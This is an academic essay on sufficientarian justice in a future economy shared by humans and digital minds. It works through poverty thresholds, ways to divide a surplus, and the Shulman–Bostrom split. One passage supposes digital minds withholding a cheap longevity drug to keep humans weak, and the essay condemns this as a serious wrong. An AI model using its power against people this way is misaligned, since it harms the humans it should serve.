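Most Western European countries measure poverty with a line that is a constant proportion of average income, which makes e equal to 1. In the World Bank paper *What Does Adam Smith’s Linen Shirt Have to do with Global Poverty?*, the economist Martin Ravallion criticises such lines because they imply that the cost of social inclusion falls to zero as average income does, whereas a respectable shirt costs a poor person as much as anyone else. With Shaohua Chen, he proposed "weakly relative" lines, which rise more slowly than income. Their line stayed at $1.25 a day until a country's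 average consumption reached $2 a day, then rose by one dollar for every three dollars of extra consumption. With a weakly relative line, unlike a proportional one, measured poverty falls if all incomes grow at the same rate. On Ravallion and Chen's measure, 63% of people in developing countries were poor in 1981 and 47% in 2005.

The World Bank's "societal poverty line" has a similar form. In 2017 prices, which the Bank used until its 2025 update, the line was $1.15 a day plus half of a country's median daily income or consumption, with a minimum of $2.15. According to an earlier World Bank explanation, this formula closely matches how countries' own poverty lines vary with their medians.

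Lines like these give a defender of the split a realistic e well below 1 only at low incomes. If the median rises from $3 to $6 a day, the societal line rises from $2.65 to $4.15, which makes e about 0.65. If the median rises from $30 to $60, the line nearly doubles too, and e is about 0.95, because the fixed $1.15 matters less as people get richer. For a country that started with a median of $10 and grew 6,900-fold, e would average about 0.98, and the line would be nearly a fixed proportion of income.

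Rich countries may choose higher poverty lines because they can afford to help more people, so their higher lines don't show that the cost of having enough rises that fast. Sen criticises a British practice that explicitly tied the poverty line to what the state provided, by counting as poor anyone whose income was below the benefit it paid. The real value of that benefit doubled between 1948 and 1975, rising faster than average incomes. With such a line, a government that increases benefits also increases measured poverty, and it can reduce measured poverty by cutting them. But what people lack doesn't depend on what others are willing or able to provide. As Sen says, "Inescapable poverty is still poverty." If "enough" meant whatever digital minds had agreed to give humans, any share, however small, would be enough.

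### Contentment and freedom beside richer neighbours

In Sen's cases enough money solves the problem, since the labourer can buy the shirt. Other sufficientarians allow that the gap itself can push people below the threshold, as Huseby does for contentment and Axelsen and Nielsen do for freedom. Nussbaum's "multiple realizability" has a similar effect, because it lets each society specify the basic capabilities according to its own beliefs and circumstances. What counts as adequate education, for example, can depend on what the society expects.

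Knight stresses that these views oppose inequality only when it happens to be harmful. Sufficiency gives a reason to narrow a gap only when the gap lowers someone's contentment below the threshold, and it favours inequality where an unequal distribution gets more people to the threshold. So e here depends on human psychology and on how humans and digital minds live together, and no principle can fix it in advance.

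People may not compare themselves with digital minds very much. Few of us feel deprived because a data centre uses more electricity than our whole town. But minds that make jokes, argue with us and apply for the same jobs would be harder to ignore.

The effect on freedom is a sounder reason for the threshold to rise, because it depends on power rather than envy. When two parties compete for a verdict, an election or a piece of land, how much each needs depends on how much the other can spend. No fixed sum is enough, and this part of the budget has an e of about 1. Because such a part quickly comes to dominate the total, it could make the split fail by itself.

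But giving humans more money may be the wrong remedy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that free speech would need to be adapted for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws restrict what billionaires and corporations can do. A cap on what either side may spend on a lawsuit or an election would keep humans' costs low however large G became. If enforced, such rules could help humans more than a hundredfold increase in their share.

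### Whom to compare humans with

Anyone who uses a relative line has to say whose resources set it. A common line for human societies is 60% of median income. Sen mentions such a line because, unlike one that always classes the bottom tenth as poor, it allows a society to have no poor people.

If the median counts only humans and they divide their share evenly, nobody falls below 60% of the median, however small the share. If the split applied to today's output, each human would receive about $1.45 a year and the poverty line would be about 87 cents, so everyone would starve despite being above the line. Sen makes the same objection to purely relative measures, using the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, when starvation was so widespread that comparisons between people could easily fail to show it. The societal line does better because part of it is fixed. If all humans had the same income,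 they would reach that line only at $2.30 a day or more.

If we again assume that output has grown 6,900 times and that humans divide their share evenly, including the rest of the economy changes the answer completely.

| Where the line is | Amount each human needs | Required human share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the human median | 60% of whatever each human gets | Any share |
| 60% of total output per human | $60 million | 60% |
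| 60% of average income, with 100 digital minds per human | $590,000 | 0.6% |
| 60% of average income, with 10,000 digital minds per human | $6,000 | 0.006% |

In the last two rows, every new digital mind lowers the average, so digital minds could reduce what humans need to reach the threshold by making more copies of themselves. Once there were about 6,000 digital minds for every human, the split would meet the threshold. Oddly, humans would have reached it without any improvement in their lives.

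A threshold based on digital minds' welfare rather than their wealth has the opposite problem. Super-beneficiaries might enjoy more welfare than any human could, so a threshold set at some fraction of their welfare might be out of reach for humans even if they owned everything.

Sen's argument suggests that the relevant group is the one whose life the labourer shares, because other people's possessions matter to him by shaping the customs of the community he has to live in. Mark Peacock examines the difficulties of using the community in this way and compares how Sen, Smith and Townsend do it. He also argues that Sen's approach leaves room for "affluent poor" people. Humans under the split could be an example if they were richer than anyone alive today but unable to take part in the society around them.

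Humans would probably belong to two communities. The first would be mostly human and include their friendships, families and standards of respectable dress. A threshold based on the human median, with an absolute minimum below it, seems right for this community. In the second, humans might share courts, markets and politics with digital minds, and the resources they would need to hold their own would depend on the digital minds' resources and on the rules. A defender of the split can reasonably say that the first community accounts for most of a human life, but they still need an answer for the second, where the resources humans need could grow without limit.

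### Longer lives and enhanced minds

The threshold might also rise because people discover how to live better, regardless of who benefits from the discovery. It could still be absolute in Timmer's sense, since its level would depend on what is possible and not on what others have. Similarly, when Townsend argued that necessities change too much for absolute need to make sense, Sen replied that a need can be absolute and still change over time.

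Bostrom and Shulman expect gains from advanced AI including extreme longevity, cognitive enhancement and, for people who become digital minds, thinking that is orders of magnitude faster. It is not obvious whether a person with a comfortable life but none of these would have enough.

The case for including longevity is stronger. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes living to the end of a human life "of normal length", and what is normal can change. If most people lived to 150, a woman who died at 80 because she couldn't get life-extending treatment would have died early. Similarly, a child who dies today of an infection that antibiotics would cure has been denied something she was owed, although nobody had antibiotics in 1800.

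Sen's remark about inescapable poverty complicates this precedent. If the modern child is deprived, then presumably the child in 1800 was too, and antibiotics only made it possible to help. Similarly, death at 80 is either already a deprivation, in which case almost nobody has ever had enough, or it isn't one, and inventing a treatment won't make it one. The threshold doesn't rise in either case when the treatment arrives.

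The best reply is that a sufficiency threshold is a standard for what people can claim from others, and they cannot claim what no one can provide. It was reasonable to be content with 80 years of life when there was no alternative, but it would not be if a cheap pill could add another 70. This seems right, but it makes the threshold depend on the pill's price and on what others would have to give up to supply it. If a treatment were possible but used a tenth of the world's output for each patient, hardly anyone would say that people without it had less than enough.

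Longevity might pass this test of cost. Living longer doesn't make a year of life more expensive, but it means more people are alive at once. At today's 130 million births a year and with lives of 800 years, the population would eventually reach about 104 billion, or 12.5 times today's. At G = 6,900 and with a fixed $10,000 threshold, the required share would rise from 0.01% to about 0.125%. The split would then require output to grow about 86,000-fold, far less than if the threshold followed output with e = 0.5.

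Critics of including longevity in the threshold can cite Sen's example that it would be absurd to call someone poor for being able to afford only one Cadillac a day when others in the community can buy two. They can say the same of someone who lives for 150 healthy years while others live for 1,500. The comparison is weak because a second Cadillac is almost useless to its owner, whereas the second century of a life might be as good as the first.

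Whether people would need cognitive enhancement to have enough depends largely on what they would use it for. If laws, contracts and public debate became too complicated for an ordinary human to follow, enhancement would be like the linen shirt, a new good that people needed to do something they could do before. Those denied it would have less than enough even by a modest standard. If people wanted it only to enjoy harder mathematics or richer music, going without it would not deprive them of anything humans have ever had. Many people have flourished without enhancement, so it is hard to see why its invention should mean that a life like theirs is no longer good enough.

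Faster thinking is the clearest example of something to exclude from the threshold, because someone who became a digital mind could always use more hardware to think even faster. A sufficientarian could accept Bostrom and Shulman's "posthuman" option as a right to become a digital mind, with enough hardware to live at an ordinary speed afterwards.

This doesn't imply that digital minds may withhold cheap improvements from humans. If they refused to share a longevity drug that cost almost nothing, they would be acting wastefully, showing contempt, or using their power to keep humans weak. Those are serious wrongs, and a sufficientarian can condemn them without claiming that every human without the drug has less than enough. That claim is stronger when some humans have the treatment and others don't. If careers took sixty years of training because most people lived for centuries, someone with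 an ordinary lifespan would be shut out of them, much as a family without a car is stranded where everyone else drives.

### When enough becomes a share

A threshold that always rises with what is possible is open to the objection that it is really a demand for a relative share. When e = 1 in the formula, growth cancels out, and humans need 69% of output whether the economy grows tenfold or a millionfold. Requiring that humans always have as much as growth allows would then make the same demands of digital minds as requiring that humans always have 69%, so talking about "enough" would add nothing. Such a threshold would also defeat Frankfurt's purpose, which was to get people to ask what their own lives require instead of how they compare with others.

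Sen raises a similar problem for purely relative views of poverty, under which gains that everyone shares tend not to count as progress. If e is fixed at 1, every human could become a thousand times richer without getting any closer to the threshold.

The objection is decisive against a threshold that rises by definition, but it doesn't refute Sen's view, on which the cost of taking part in a society rises only if the society changes in ways that make taking part more expensive. The two views differ most clearly when people become poorer. If T were proportional to output, a famine that halved everyone's income would also halve what they needed. Sen points out that when the Dutch suddenly became much poorer, their requirements didn't fall to match. A threshold indexed to growth should therefore have a minimum, as the societal poverty line does.

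Some things become possible because people know more, and others only because there are more resources to spend on each person. Once somebody has discovered a cure or written a piece of software, others can often copy it cheaply, so a threshold that included it could rise in quality while costing little more. A threshold that rose with the second kind would in effect be a claim to a share of total resources. A sufficientarian can consistently include the first kind and exclude the second. That would probably keep e well below 1, though nobody can say with confidence that it would be below 0.36.

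According to the World Bank, low-income countries typically set their national poverty lines by calculating the cost of a food basket based on what people eat and adding an estimate of their other needs. They revise the result as habits and survey methods change. A human floor could work in the same way, starting from a list of what people need to live well and take part in society. A review every few years could add a guardian AI or a longevity drug to the list. The threshold would then rise for a stated reason that others could dispute, not merely because output had grown.

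## Dividing what is left above the threshold

Once the economy is large, a floor for humans determines very little of how resources are divided. If output grew to ten thousand times its 2026 level, guaranteeing every human $10,000 a year would take 0.0065% of it and leave the rest to divide. Once every human has enough, some sufficientarians place no further requirements on how the surplus is divided, while others apply a second principle to it or cap what anyone may hold. This sets aside for now any digital minds that might fall below a threshold of their own.

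### No further principle

Frankfurt's negative thesis is that no distributive principle applies once everyone has enough. David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen, whose threshold is freedom from duress, agree that above it "inequalities are irrelevant from the point of view of justice" (quoted in Colin Hickey's *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*). In the economy just described, any human share from 0.0065% to 100% is acceptable on this view. That includes the split, since 0.01% would give each human $15,400 a year, and policy A, under which humans keep everything. Under the negative thesis, then, humans have no complaint about the split, and digital minds that have enough have no complaint if humans refuse it.

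Read strictly, the sufficiency thesis also permits waste. *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (Nielsen 2017) discusses an example from Liam Shields with six people and a threshold of 5. In one distribution, five people are at 1,000 and the sixth is at 5. In another, all six are at 5. The first is better for five people and worse for nobody, yet the strict thesis gives no reason to prefer it.

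Nielsen accepts this and thinks it looks absurd because of the numbers. If a welfare level of 5 already includes a secure income, good housing, stable health and good schools for one's children, he can't see what a level two hundred times as high would be. He doubts that welfare can be multiplied by two hundred the way money can.

This is a fair point about humans, but it doesn't carry over to super-beneficiaries, because a digital mind that uses extra hardware to live a thousand subjective years instead of five has gained something easy to describe. A strict defender of the negative thesis would have to be indifferent between giving it those years and wasting the fuel.

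Crisp's version avoids this. Above his threshold, equality and priority no longer matter, but the size of the benefits and the number of people who get them still do. Knight notes that even Frankfurt's doctrine leaves room for maximising total welfare once everyone has enough. On this weaker reading, the surplus should go to whoever would gain the most from it, who are by definition the super-beneficiaries. Crisp's example was about fine wine in Beverly Hills, not digital minds, but his view is probably the closest the literature comes to a ready-made defence of the split.

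### The hospital and the generous donor

Critics call the negative thesis objectionably indifferent to inequality. The best-known example is Paula Casal's, from 2007, in which every patient in a hospital already has enough medicine, food and comfort when the hospital receives an enormous donation. The money pays for visitors' rooms, delicious meals and the best of world cinema, and the administrators arbitrarily reserve all of it for a few patients. Casal thinks this is plainly unfair, but the negative thesis gives no grounds for objecting. She also points out that if a progressive tax and a regressive one would both leave everyone with enough, a defender of the negative thesis has no reason to prefer the progressive one.

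Policy A resembles the hospital more closely than the split does. Under A, one group would keep a vast surplus only because it controlled the resources first. The split also favours one group, but at least it does so because that group's members would gain more.

According to Timmer, Axelsen and Nielsen reply that indifference is plausible once people are free from duress. Their threshold avoids much of the objection because they allow that some freedoms depend on relative shares. A surplus that let its owners dominate everyone else would push the others below the threshold, so the remaining inequalities should be more like unequal access to good films. Even so, the administrators seem to do something wrong. Robert Huseby answers that sufficientarians can condemn disrespectful practices without believing that equality matters in itself.

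Knight offers a case against that answer. Two people, Advantaged at 999 units and Most Advantaged at 1,000, are the best-off people who have ever lived, and nobody else is alive. Advantaged has one unit less because a third person, now dead, discriminated against her because of her race. Knight thinks that anyone with a spare unit should give it to Advantaged. He argues that condemning the dead person's conduct isn't enough, because the resulting distribution is itself bad. If he is right, digital minds would have a complaint when humans shut them out of the surplus merely for not being human, however well they lived.

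Philipp Kanschik takes up the tax example and, in Timmer's summary, argues that indifference is compatible with progressive taxation. One reason might be that a tax on someone who barely has enough could push her below the threshold if she fell ill, whereas the same tax on a billionaire could not. This would be a good reason to fund the human floor by taxing digital minds that have far more than enough. But it would not help us choose between taxing a digital mind with a thousand times enough and taxing one with a million times enough, and under the split most of the economy might belong to such minds.

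### Reasons that change at the threshold

Shields replaces the negative thesis with the shift thesis, which holds that people above the threshold still have claims, but the weight of those claims changes in a different way as they become better off. Suppose the threshold is 100 and an extra unit for someone at zero has a moral weight of 10. If the weight falls by 0.05 with each unit gained, it reaches 5 at the threshold. Above the threshold it continues to fall from 5, but by only 0.01 per unit.

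With these invented weights, a unit of welfare counts for 5 for a human at 100 and 2 for a digital mind at 400. If the same resources gave the digital mind more than 2.5 times as much welfare as the human, the digital mind would have the stronger claim to them. Different weights could reverse this. The shift thesis doesn't specify how our reasons change, so it is compatible with the split but doesn't imply it.

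Nielsen objects that the shift looks more like two separate sets of reasons than a bend in a single curve. There is a strong reason to get people to the threshold, and other reasons, perhaps of fairness, take over above it. Shields must then say how the two compare. If the reason to provide enough always takes priority, Nielsen thinks the view is indistinguishable from the pluralism of an egalitarian like Temkin. If it doesn't, large gains above the threshold can outweigh somebody's lack of enough, and providing enough becomes one consideration among many. Humans under the split would then be as exposed as they are under Knight's weighted priority.

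### Sufficiency first, another principle second

A simpler arrangement gives sufficiency lexical priority and then applies a familiar principle to what remains. Timmer calls such principles "range principles" because each governs one range on the scale. Above the threshold, the principle could be egalitarian, prioritarian or utilitarian, or it could respect the results of fair transactions. That last option would leave the surplus with its rightful owners, so if humans owned everything at the start, they could keep nearly all of the surplus.

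To compare the other principles in a small model, suppose there are 100 digital minds per human, and each gets 100 times as much welfare from any amount of resources as a human would. Welfare rises in proportion to resources for both, and the economy is so large that meeting the floor takes a negligible share of its resources.

| Rule for the surplus | Human share of resources |
|---|---|
| Greatest total welfare | Only the cost of the floor |
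| Mild priority for the worse off (add up the square roots of welfare) | 0.01% |
| Stronger priority for the worse off (add up the logarithms of welfare) | 1% |
| Equal resources per head | 1% |
| Equal welfare per head | 50% |

Under the first rule, resources moved from a human above the floor to a digital mind produce a hundred times as much welfare, so the transfers stop only when humans are at the floor. Taking square roots gives each additional unit of welfare less value the more someone already has. The best division then gives each digital mind 100 times as many resources as a human, and since there are 100 digital minds per human, humans get one part in 10,001. With logarithms, doubling someone's welfare is worth the same whoever they are, so efficiency makes no difference and everyone gets equal resources. Equal welfare requires giving each human 100 times as much as each digital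 mind, so humans together get half of the resources being divided.

The model leaves out the important fact that humans who already have enough would probably gain less and less from extra resources. Including this effect would lower the human share under the two priority rules. But an equality rule could easily exclude the split. Under equal resources, humans would get 0.01% only if there were 9,999 digital minds per human. Under equal welfare, with digital minds 100 times as efficient at turning resources into welfare, there would have to be about a million per human.

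To get from sufficiency to the split by way of total welfare, a defender has to add four things:

1. Above the threshold, the best division is the one with the most welfare in total.
2. The welfare of digital minds counts in that total just as human welfare does.
3. Super-beneficiaries really exist, and they go on gaining more from extra resources than humans would, however much they already have.
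4. The floor costs exactly 0.01% of resources, or else there is a separate reason for humans to have more than the floor.

If the economy grew a millionfold, a floor of $10,000 per person would cost about 0.000065% of output, and Shulman and Bostrom's split would give humans roughly 150 times that. A rule that maximized total welfare would take the excess away from humans. Their figure must therefore rest on something other than welfare above the threshold, such as the terms of a bargain or a margin against mistakes about what humans need.

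A sufficientarian could also use different principles for different goods. Timmer suggests something like this for education. Below the threshold, inequality might matter because it is good to be educated, and above it because a much better education lets some people get ahead of others. A sufficientarian could similarly require equality in votes and access to courts while distributing energy and hardware to maximize total welfare. But once there were many digital minds, equal votes would give humans little control.

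### Unfairness that a second principle can't reach

A second principle applies only after sufficiency has been achieved as far as possible. Knight uses this to make an objection he believes is new. Suppose the threshold is 100, and one distribution gives three people 200, 200 and 99, while another gives them 300, 100 and 100. Lexical sufficientarians must choose the second, because everyone in it has enough. Yet one person then loses half of what she had, and another who was already well off gains 100 units, so that a third can gain one. The second distribution is also about twice as unequal by the usual statistical measure.

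In the hospital case, everyone has enough whatever the administrators do, so a sufficientarian can answer the critics by adding a principle of equality or priority for the surplus. Here that second principle never applies, because sufficiency has already settled the choice.

Giving up lexical priority is not enough to rank the first distribution higher either. The second has 500 units in total and the first has 499, so a view that only gave extra weight to units below the threshold would still favor the second. To favor the first, a theory has to give weight to how the surplus is spread and allow this to outweigh a small shortfall.

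A similar choice could arise among digital minds. Suppose under one constitution they shared the surplus evenly, but a clerical failure left one human slightly short of enough. Under another, every human had enough and a single digital mind owned the whole surplus. Lexical sufficiency favours the second constitution. A defender could reply that correcting the first constitution's failure would take almost no resources, and usually that would be true. Knight's point holds only where the correction is unavailable, but it shows how little weight lexical priority gives to what happens to the other 99.99%.

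### Upper limits on wealth

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns defends an upper limit on wealth, a view she calls limitarianism. In its original form, the limit is the point where more money no longer helps a person flourish, and money above it has no moral weight. Hickey sets out the two main arguments for such a limit, which are that money above it could meet other people's urgent needs and that great wealth undermines democracy by buying political power.

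If everyone has enough, the argument from urgent needs no longer applies, and Robeyns intended her view for a world in which many people lack necessities. The democratic argument still applies and counts against the split, because owners of 99.99% of all resources could pay for nearly all the campaigning, lobbying and research. As Hickey observes, having enough of some political goods means having an equal share, since one vote isn't enough if others have ten.

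The idea that surplus money has no moral weight has the opposite implication. Under policy A, humans would soon reach the point where more wealth stops helping them flourish, whereas super-beneficiaries might never reach it. If the limit for each kind of mind depended on its own flourishing, a limitarian could take the surplus from humans and leave it with digital minds. But Robeyns has since moved away from claiming that surplus wealth is worthless to its owner. The claim was doubtful anyway, because a very rich person can always buy a little more health, safety or influence.

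Hickey also suggests that sufficientarians may already be committed to an upper limit. If ten people share 30 units and each is entitled to 2, nobody may hold more than 12, since the other nine need 18. By the same arithmetic, if humans need 0.01% to have enough, digital minds may together hold at most 99.99%, which is what the split gives them. Hickey concedes that such a limit may be too thin to count as limitarian, and here it would constrain only defenders of policy B.

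### Whether the surplus is a matter of justice

Axelsen and Shields (2025), in *How Thresholds Matter*, think that both sides in the dispute over indifference have often misunderstood what a threshold does. They distinguish the bounds of justice, which determine what counts as a claim of justice, from its demands, which determine how to weigh the claims that do count. For example, a demand that the state supply a fiancé is out of bounds, however lonely the person making it, so it is never weighed against other claims.

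Equality and priority are views about what justice demands, and critics have usually treated the negative thesis as a rival to them. Axelsen and Shields argue that this reading makes the thesis incoherent. A rule for weighing claims can't establish that there are no claims left to weigh, and an egalitarian could equally hold that justice ends at some threshold. The thesis makes sense as a statement about the bounds of justice. Casal's hospital is then no longer a counterexample, because patients who have enough have no claims of justice to the luxuries. But this reading needs a separate argument for drawing the boundary at the threshold.

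One possible argument is that people can reach a point where having more of the goods they care about wouldn't benefit them. Axelsen and Shields find this too narrow, because health and security can nearly always improve. They see more promise in the idea that the demands of justice can be fully met. Nussbaum can accept that a flourishing person could be healthier while denying that justice requires others to make her so. Defenders of this idea have to explain why justice concerns only flourishing, but every theory of justice has to defend its basic value in a similar way.

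Axelsen and Shields's remaining suggestion is to define justice so that the word keeps its critical force. Complaints by very rich people would then not count as claims of justice, because counting them would distract from the complaints of people who have too little. Axelsen and Shields admit that this suggestion can't stand alone. It also fits the split badly, since it depends on the present world, where many people have too little and a few have far too much.

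If claims of justice end at the threshold, humans with enough can't claim more of the surplus, and digital minds with enough can't claim it from them. A utilitarian could still say that giving it to super-beneficiaries would do the most good. But that would be a reason of beneficence, so offering the split could be admirable, and humans who kept the surplus would be ungenerous but not unjust.

Someone might go further and say that justice stops applying in an economy so rich, since Rawls and Hume thought it applies only where resources are moderately scarce. Hickey doubts that growth could end scarcity, because people's desires and competition for status would grow too. Super-beneficiaries strengthen his point, since they could always use more.

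### Leaving some of the surplus unused

These views all assume that somebody will use the surplus. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, asks whether having enough removes our justification for using up more of nature. She contrasts two views, Conservative Sufficiency and Conservationist Sufficiency, that both require enough for everyone, including future people. Under Conservative Sufficiency, once everyone has enough, anyone may transform natural resources as they like, and neither equality nor priority applies. Under Conservationist Sufficiency, equality and priority may still apply, but the best excuse for further environmental damage no longer holds.

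The conservationist view rests on the idea that need can exempt people from a duty. Thomas Aquinas held that a starving man may take another's food because his need exempts him from the duty to respect property. Casal argues that human need can likewise exempt people from a duty not to damage the environment or harm other species, but only while the need lasts. Her example is Gro Harlem Brundtland, who championed sustainable development but also supported Norwegian whaling, arguing that enough whales would remain. A conservationist can object that Norwegians didn't need the whale meat, while a conservative sufficientarian has no grounds to object.

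How much should be left alone depends on the version of conservationism. A maximal conservationist would protect as much nature as possible once humans had enough, while a minimal one would protect it only until enough was secure. A moderate one would require a stronger justification for further use as a resource became scarcer.

Conservative Sufficiency allows the split, but it also allows whoever arrives first to take everything beyond what others need. Casal objects that this makes entitlement depend on timing, which is morally arbitrary. The problem is serious when most of the surplus is in space, because the first humans or digital minds to reach other galaxies could claim them before most of the beings who might want them exist.

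Maximal conservationism, applied to space, would leave most of the accessible universe untouched. Casal's reasons for conservation only partly support this. She appeals to the interests of animals, the value of wild nature and the interests of future people. A barren asteroid has no animals to protect, but the interests of later beings still matter in space. She compares using up natural resources to renovating someone's house in their absence, with their money, and covering the garden in concrete. Turning a galaxy into computers might similarly settle choices that later minds would rather have made for themselves. This seems a good reason to use the surplus slowly, but a weak reason never to use it.

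Casal mentions in passing a view that would guarantee enough for humans, reject equality and priority, and reserve all spare resources for other species. Applied to digital minds instead of other species, this view gives almost exactly the split considered here, with a small share for humans and the rest for digital minds. But Casal favours animals because they need resources that humans merely want. That reason wouldn't apply to digital minds that already had enough, since they too would merely want more.

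### What groups choose when they don't know their place

Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would give priority to the position of the worst off. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) describes experiments that tested what people actually choose. Small groups of students discussed four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. Each group had to agree unanimously on a principle, knowing that its members would then be randomly assigned to income classes that would affect their pay.

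The groups were able to agree, and more than three quarters of them chose the highest average income with a floor. Hardly any chose Rawls's principle of maximising the lowest income. Wlodzimierz Okrasa, Tadeusz Tyszka and Grzegorz Lissowski replicated the initial experiments in Poland, where the floor was also popular. In a later American version, 470 people at two sites took part in groups of five. Their average ranking of the floor principle was 1.59, where 1 was best and 4 was worst, and only 11% ranked Rawls's principle first. The group's decision matched what 58% of them had preferred before the discussion.

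These results suggest that many people find it acceptable to put sufficiency first and total gain second, which is the structure a defender of the split needs. They are weaker evidence that people think having enough matters in itself, because a selfish and cautious person would also want a floor, as insurance against an unlucky draw. The groups could also set the floor at any level they liked, so they could consider how much average income it would cost them, whereas a sufficientarian threshold is supposed to depend on what people need.

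The principle they chose also concerns income, while the split is supposed to maximise welfare. If total output and population are fixed, average income is the same whoever gets the surplus, so the floor principle ranks the split and policy A equally. It would favour the split only if giving resources to digital minds made the economy larger.

Replacing income with welfare would help, but the result would depend on who the choosers thought they might turn out to be. The students knew they would still be human. If a chooser could turn out to be any member of a population with 100 digital minds per human, she would have a 99% chance of being digital and strong reason to want the surplus to go to them. If she knew she would be human, the same principle would lead her to policy A.

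## When digital minds must also have enough

Guaranteeing every human enough takes a small share of resources partly because the human population changes slowly. If digital minds also have a claim to enough, the resources required grow with every new copy.

### Who has a claim to enough

A sufficientarian who wanted to cover only humans would have to say what humans have that digital minds lack. Shulman and Bostrom test such answers against two principles that Bostrom formulated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. The principle of substrate non-discrimination holds that two beings have the same moral status if they function the same way and have the same conscious experience, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination holds that the moral status of two such beings also doesn't depend on how they came to exist, whether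 by birth or copying.

Suppose engineers simulate a woman's brain so exactly that the simulation thinks and feels as she does. A sufficientarian might say that she must have enough because she can be content or wretched, or because she has an interest in living free from duress. Both reasons apply equally to the simulation. Anyone who excluded it would have to give some other reason.

Most digital minds wouldn't be copies of anyone. Some could differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's, and the two principles don't directly settle how to treat beings that function differently. A sufficientarian therefore has to decide how much of a mind a system needs before it has a claim, which matters a great deal under the headcount rule. If a digital thermostat counted as a being with one preference, the way to increase the number of beings with enough using the fewest resources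 would be to build thermostats and set them correctly.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks moral status comes in degrees and could exceed the human level. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman status a super-patient. If shortfalls mattered more in beings of higher status, a super-patient slightly short of enough could take precedence over a destitute human. A sufficientarian can avoid this result by treating status as all or nothing, so that every being with moral status has an equal claim to enough.

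Humans might try to justify a special privilege in other ways. Some contractarian theories base justice on terms that the parties would agree to, so humans with great power over digital minds would be entitled to a correspondingly large share. But that entitlement would pass to the digital minds if they became more powerful. Humans might also argue that communities may favour their own members, as states do when they give more to poor citizens than to poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom reply that many digital minds would belong to our communities as advisers, factory workers or personal assistants, and might be closer to us than human strangers on the other side of the world. They also warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

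### A common threshold or one for each kind of mind

A sufficiency threshold can cover digital minds without giving them the same amount of money as humans. A threshold of $10,000 a year for everyone would give many digital minds far more than they needed, and one set low enough for digital minds would leave humans to starve. A uniform level of welfare is more plausible, but some kinds of mind, like Crisp's contented dog, would always fall below it.

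The alternative is to ask what is enough for a being of a given kind. Kyllönen, in *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics*, takes this approach to animals and other organisms. He sets one threshold for individuals, based on what flourishing is for a member of their species, and another for populations. The individual threshold is compatible with the two non-discrimination principles because it depends on what a being is like, not what it is made of. A simulated human would have the same welfare threshold as a biological one, though reaching it might take far fewer resources.

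Extending this to digital minds is difficult because engineers would choose their natures. One company could design a mind that would flourish forever once a red button had been pressed. Another could design a mind that couldn't flourish without its own power station. If the threshold follows a being's nature, the first mind needs nothing more after the button is pressed, while the second has a claim to a power station.

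Digital minds that can be made content with very little are also easy to exploit. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether there is something objectionable about engineering the preferences of new minds so that they consent to human privileges. They compare this to parents genetically engineering a child to have particular dispositions, which would be more controversial than teaching the child the same values. If actual contentment is enough, a mind built to be content with servitude has no grounds for complaint. Frankfurt's other condition, that it be reasonable to be content, could rule this out, but only if the standard of reasonableness doesn't come from the mind's own design.

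A threshold based on a being's nature seems right for minds that already exist, but it needs a separate rule about which natures people may create. Without one, designers could create minds with claims of any size on resources.

### The basic-income problem

Even modest claims add up if there are enough claimants. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone that would replace wages lost to AI. If digital minds had at least as strong a claim to this income as humans, they could exhaust the budget by copying themselves.

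Suppose output has grown to 6,900 times today's and a tenth of it goes to an equal basic income. If only humans receive it, they get about $10 million a year each. With 1,000 digital minds per human, everyone gets about $10,000. With 10,000 digital minds per human, everyone gets about $1,000, which is a tenth of what a human needs. The payment could keep falling towards a digital mind's subsistence level. Spending the money wherever it does the most good would be no better for humans, because a sum that kept one human alive for a short time could keep a digital mind running for much longer.

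A sufficientarian would instead pay each being the cost of reaching its own threshold. The energy example from Shulman and Bostrom implies that 120 digital minds can live on what one human uses, so if a human needs $10,000 a year, a digital mind needs about $83. The same budget would then cover about 120,000 digital minds per human instead of 1,000. That increase is only about seven doublings, so if the digital population doubled every month, the money would run out about seven months later.

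Using the whole of output instead of a tenth gives the absolute limit. If N is the number of humans, M the number of digital minds and W total yearly output, everyone can have enough only while

N × 10,000 + M × 83 ≤ W

The table uses a rounded output of $120 trillion for 2026 and assumes that the human population stays the same.

| Output compared with 2026 | Most digital minds that can have enough | Digital minds per human |
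|---|---|---|
| The same | 440 billion | 53 |
| 10 times | 13 trillion | 1,600 |
| 100 times | 140 trillion | 17,000 |
| 1,000 times | 1.4 quadrillion | 170,000 |
| 6,900 times | 10 quadrillion | 1.2 million |

Economic growth raises the limit, but copying could increase the number of digital minds faster than output grows. Suppose there are a billion digital minds today, their number doubles every six months, and output doubles every year. They would reach the limit in about ten and a half years, when there would be roughly two quadrillion of them.

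The $83 figure is only an illustration. The calculation applies a hypothetical ratio for energy to every cost of living, and running an advanced AI system continuously for a year can easily cost much more at present. It also equates survival with having enough for a digital mind. If copying drove wages down to bare running costs, every digital mind might survive without help and still be below a more generous threshold. In that case, Shulman and Bostrom's remark that population growth could make claims to transfers "effectively insatiable" would be almost literally true, because any increase in wages would bring more minds into existence until wages fell again.

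### When there is too little for everyone

Once the number of digital minds passes the limit, the headcount rule could favour leaving every human with nothing, because the money that gives one human enough would give 120 digital minds enough. With output at 6,900 times today's, the money needed to give every human enough would do the same for about a trillion digital minds. The rule would therefore favour this alarming outcome if their number exceeded the limit by a trillion, or about a hundredth of one per cent.

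Rules that count the size of shortfalls don't necessarily do better. Suppose that each being's level rises evenly from 0 to 100 as its income rises from nothing to the cost of reaching its threshold. Giving $83 to a digital mind then removes a shortfall of 100 units, while giving it to a human removes less than one unit. Adding up shortfalls therefore favours digital minds just as strongly as counting the beings below their thresholds does.

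Squaring the shortfalls usually protects the worst off, but it helps only a little here. The best division under that rule makes each human's shortfall 120 times as large as each digital mind's. If shortages left each digital mind half a unit below the threshold, each human would be 60 units below it. Once each digital mind was five-sixths of a unit short, humans would get nothing.

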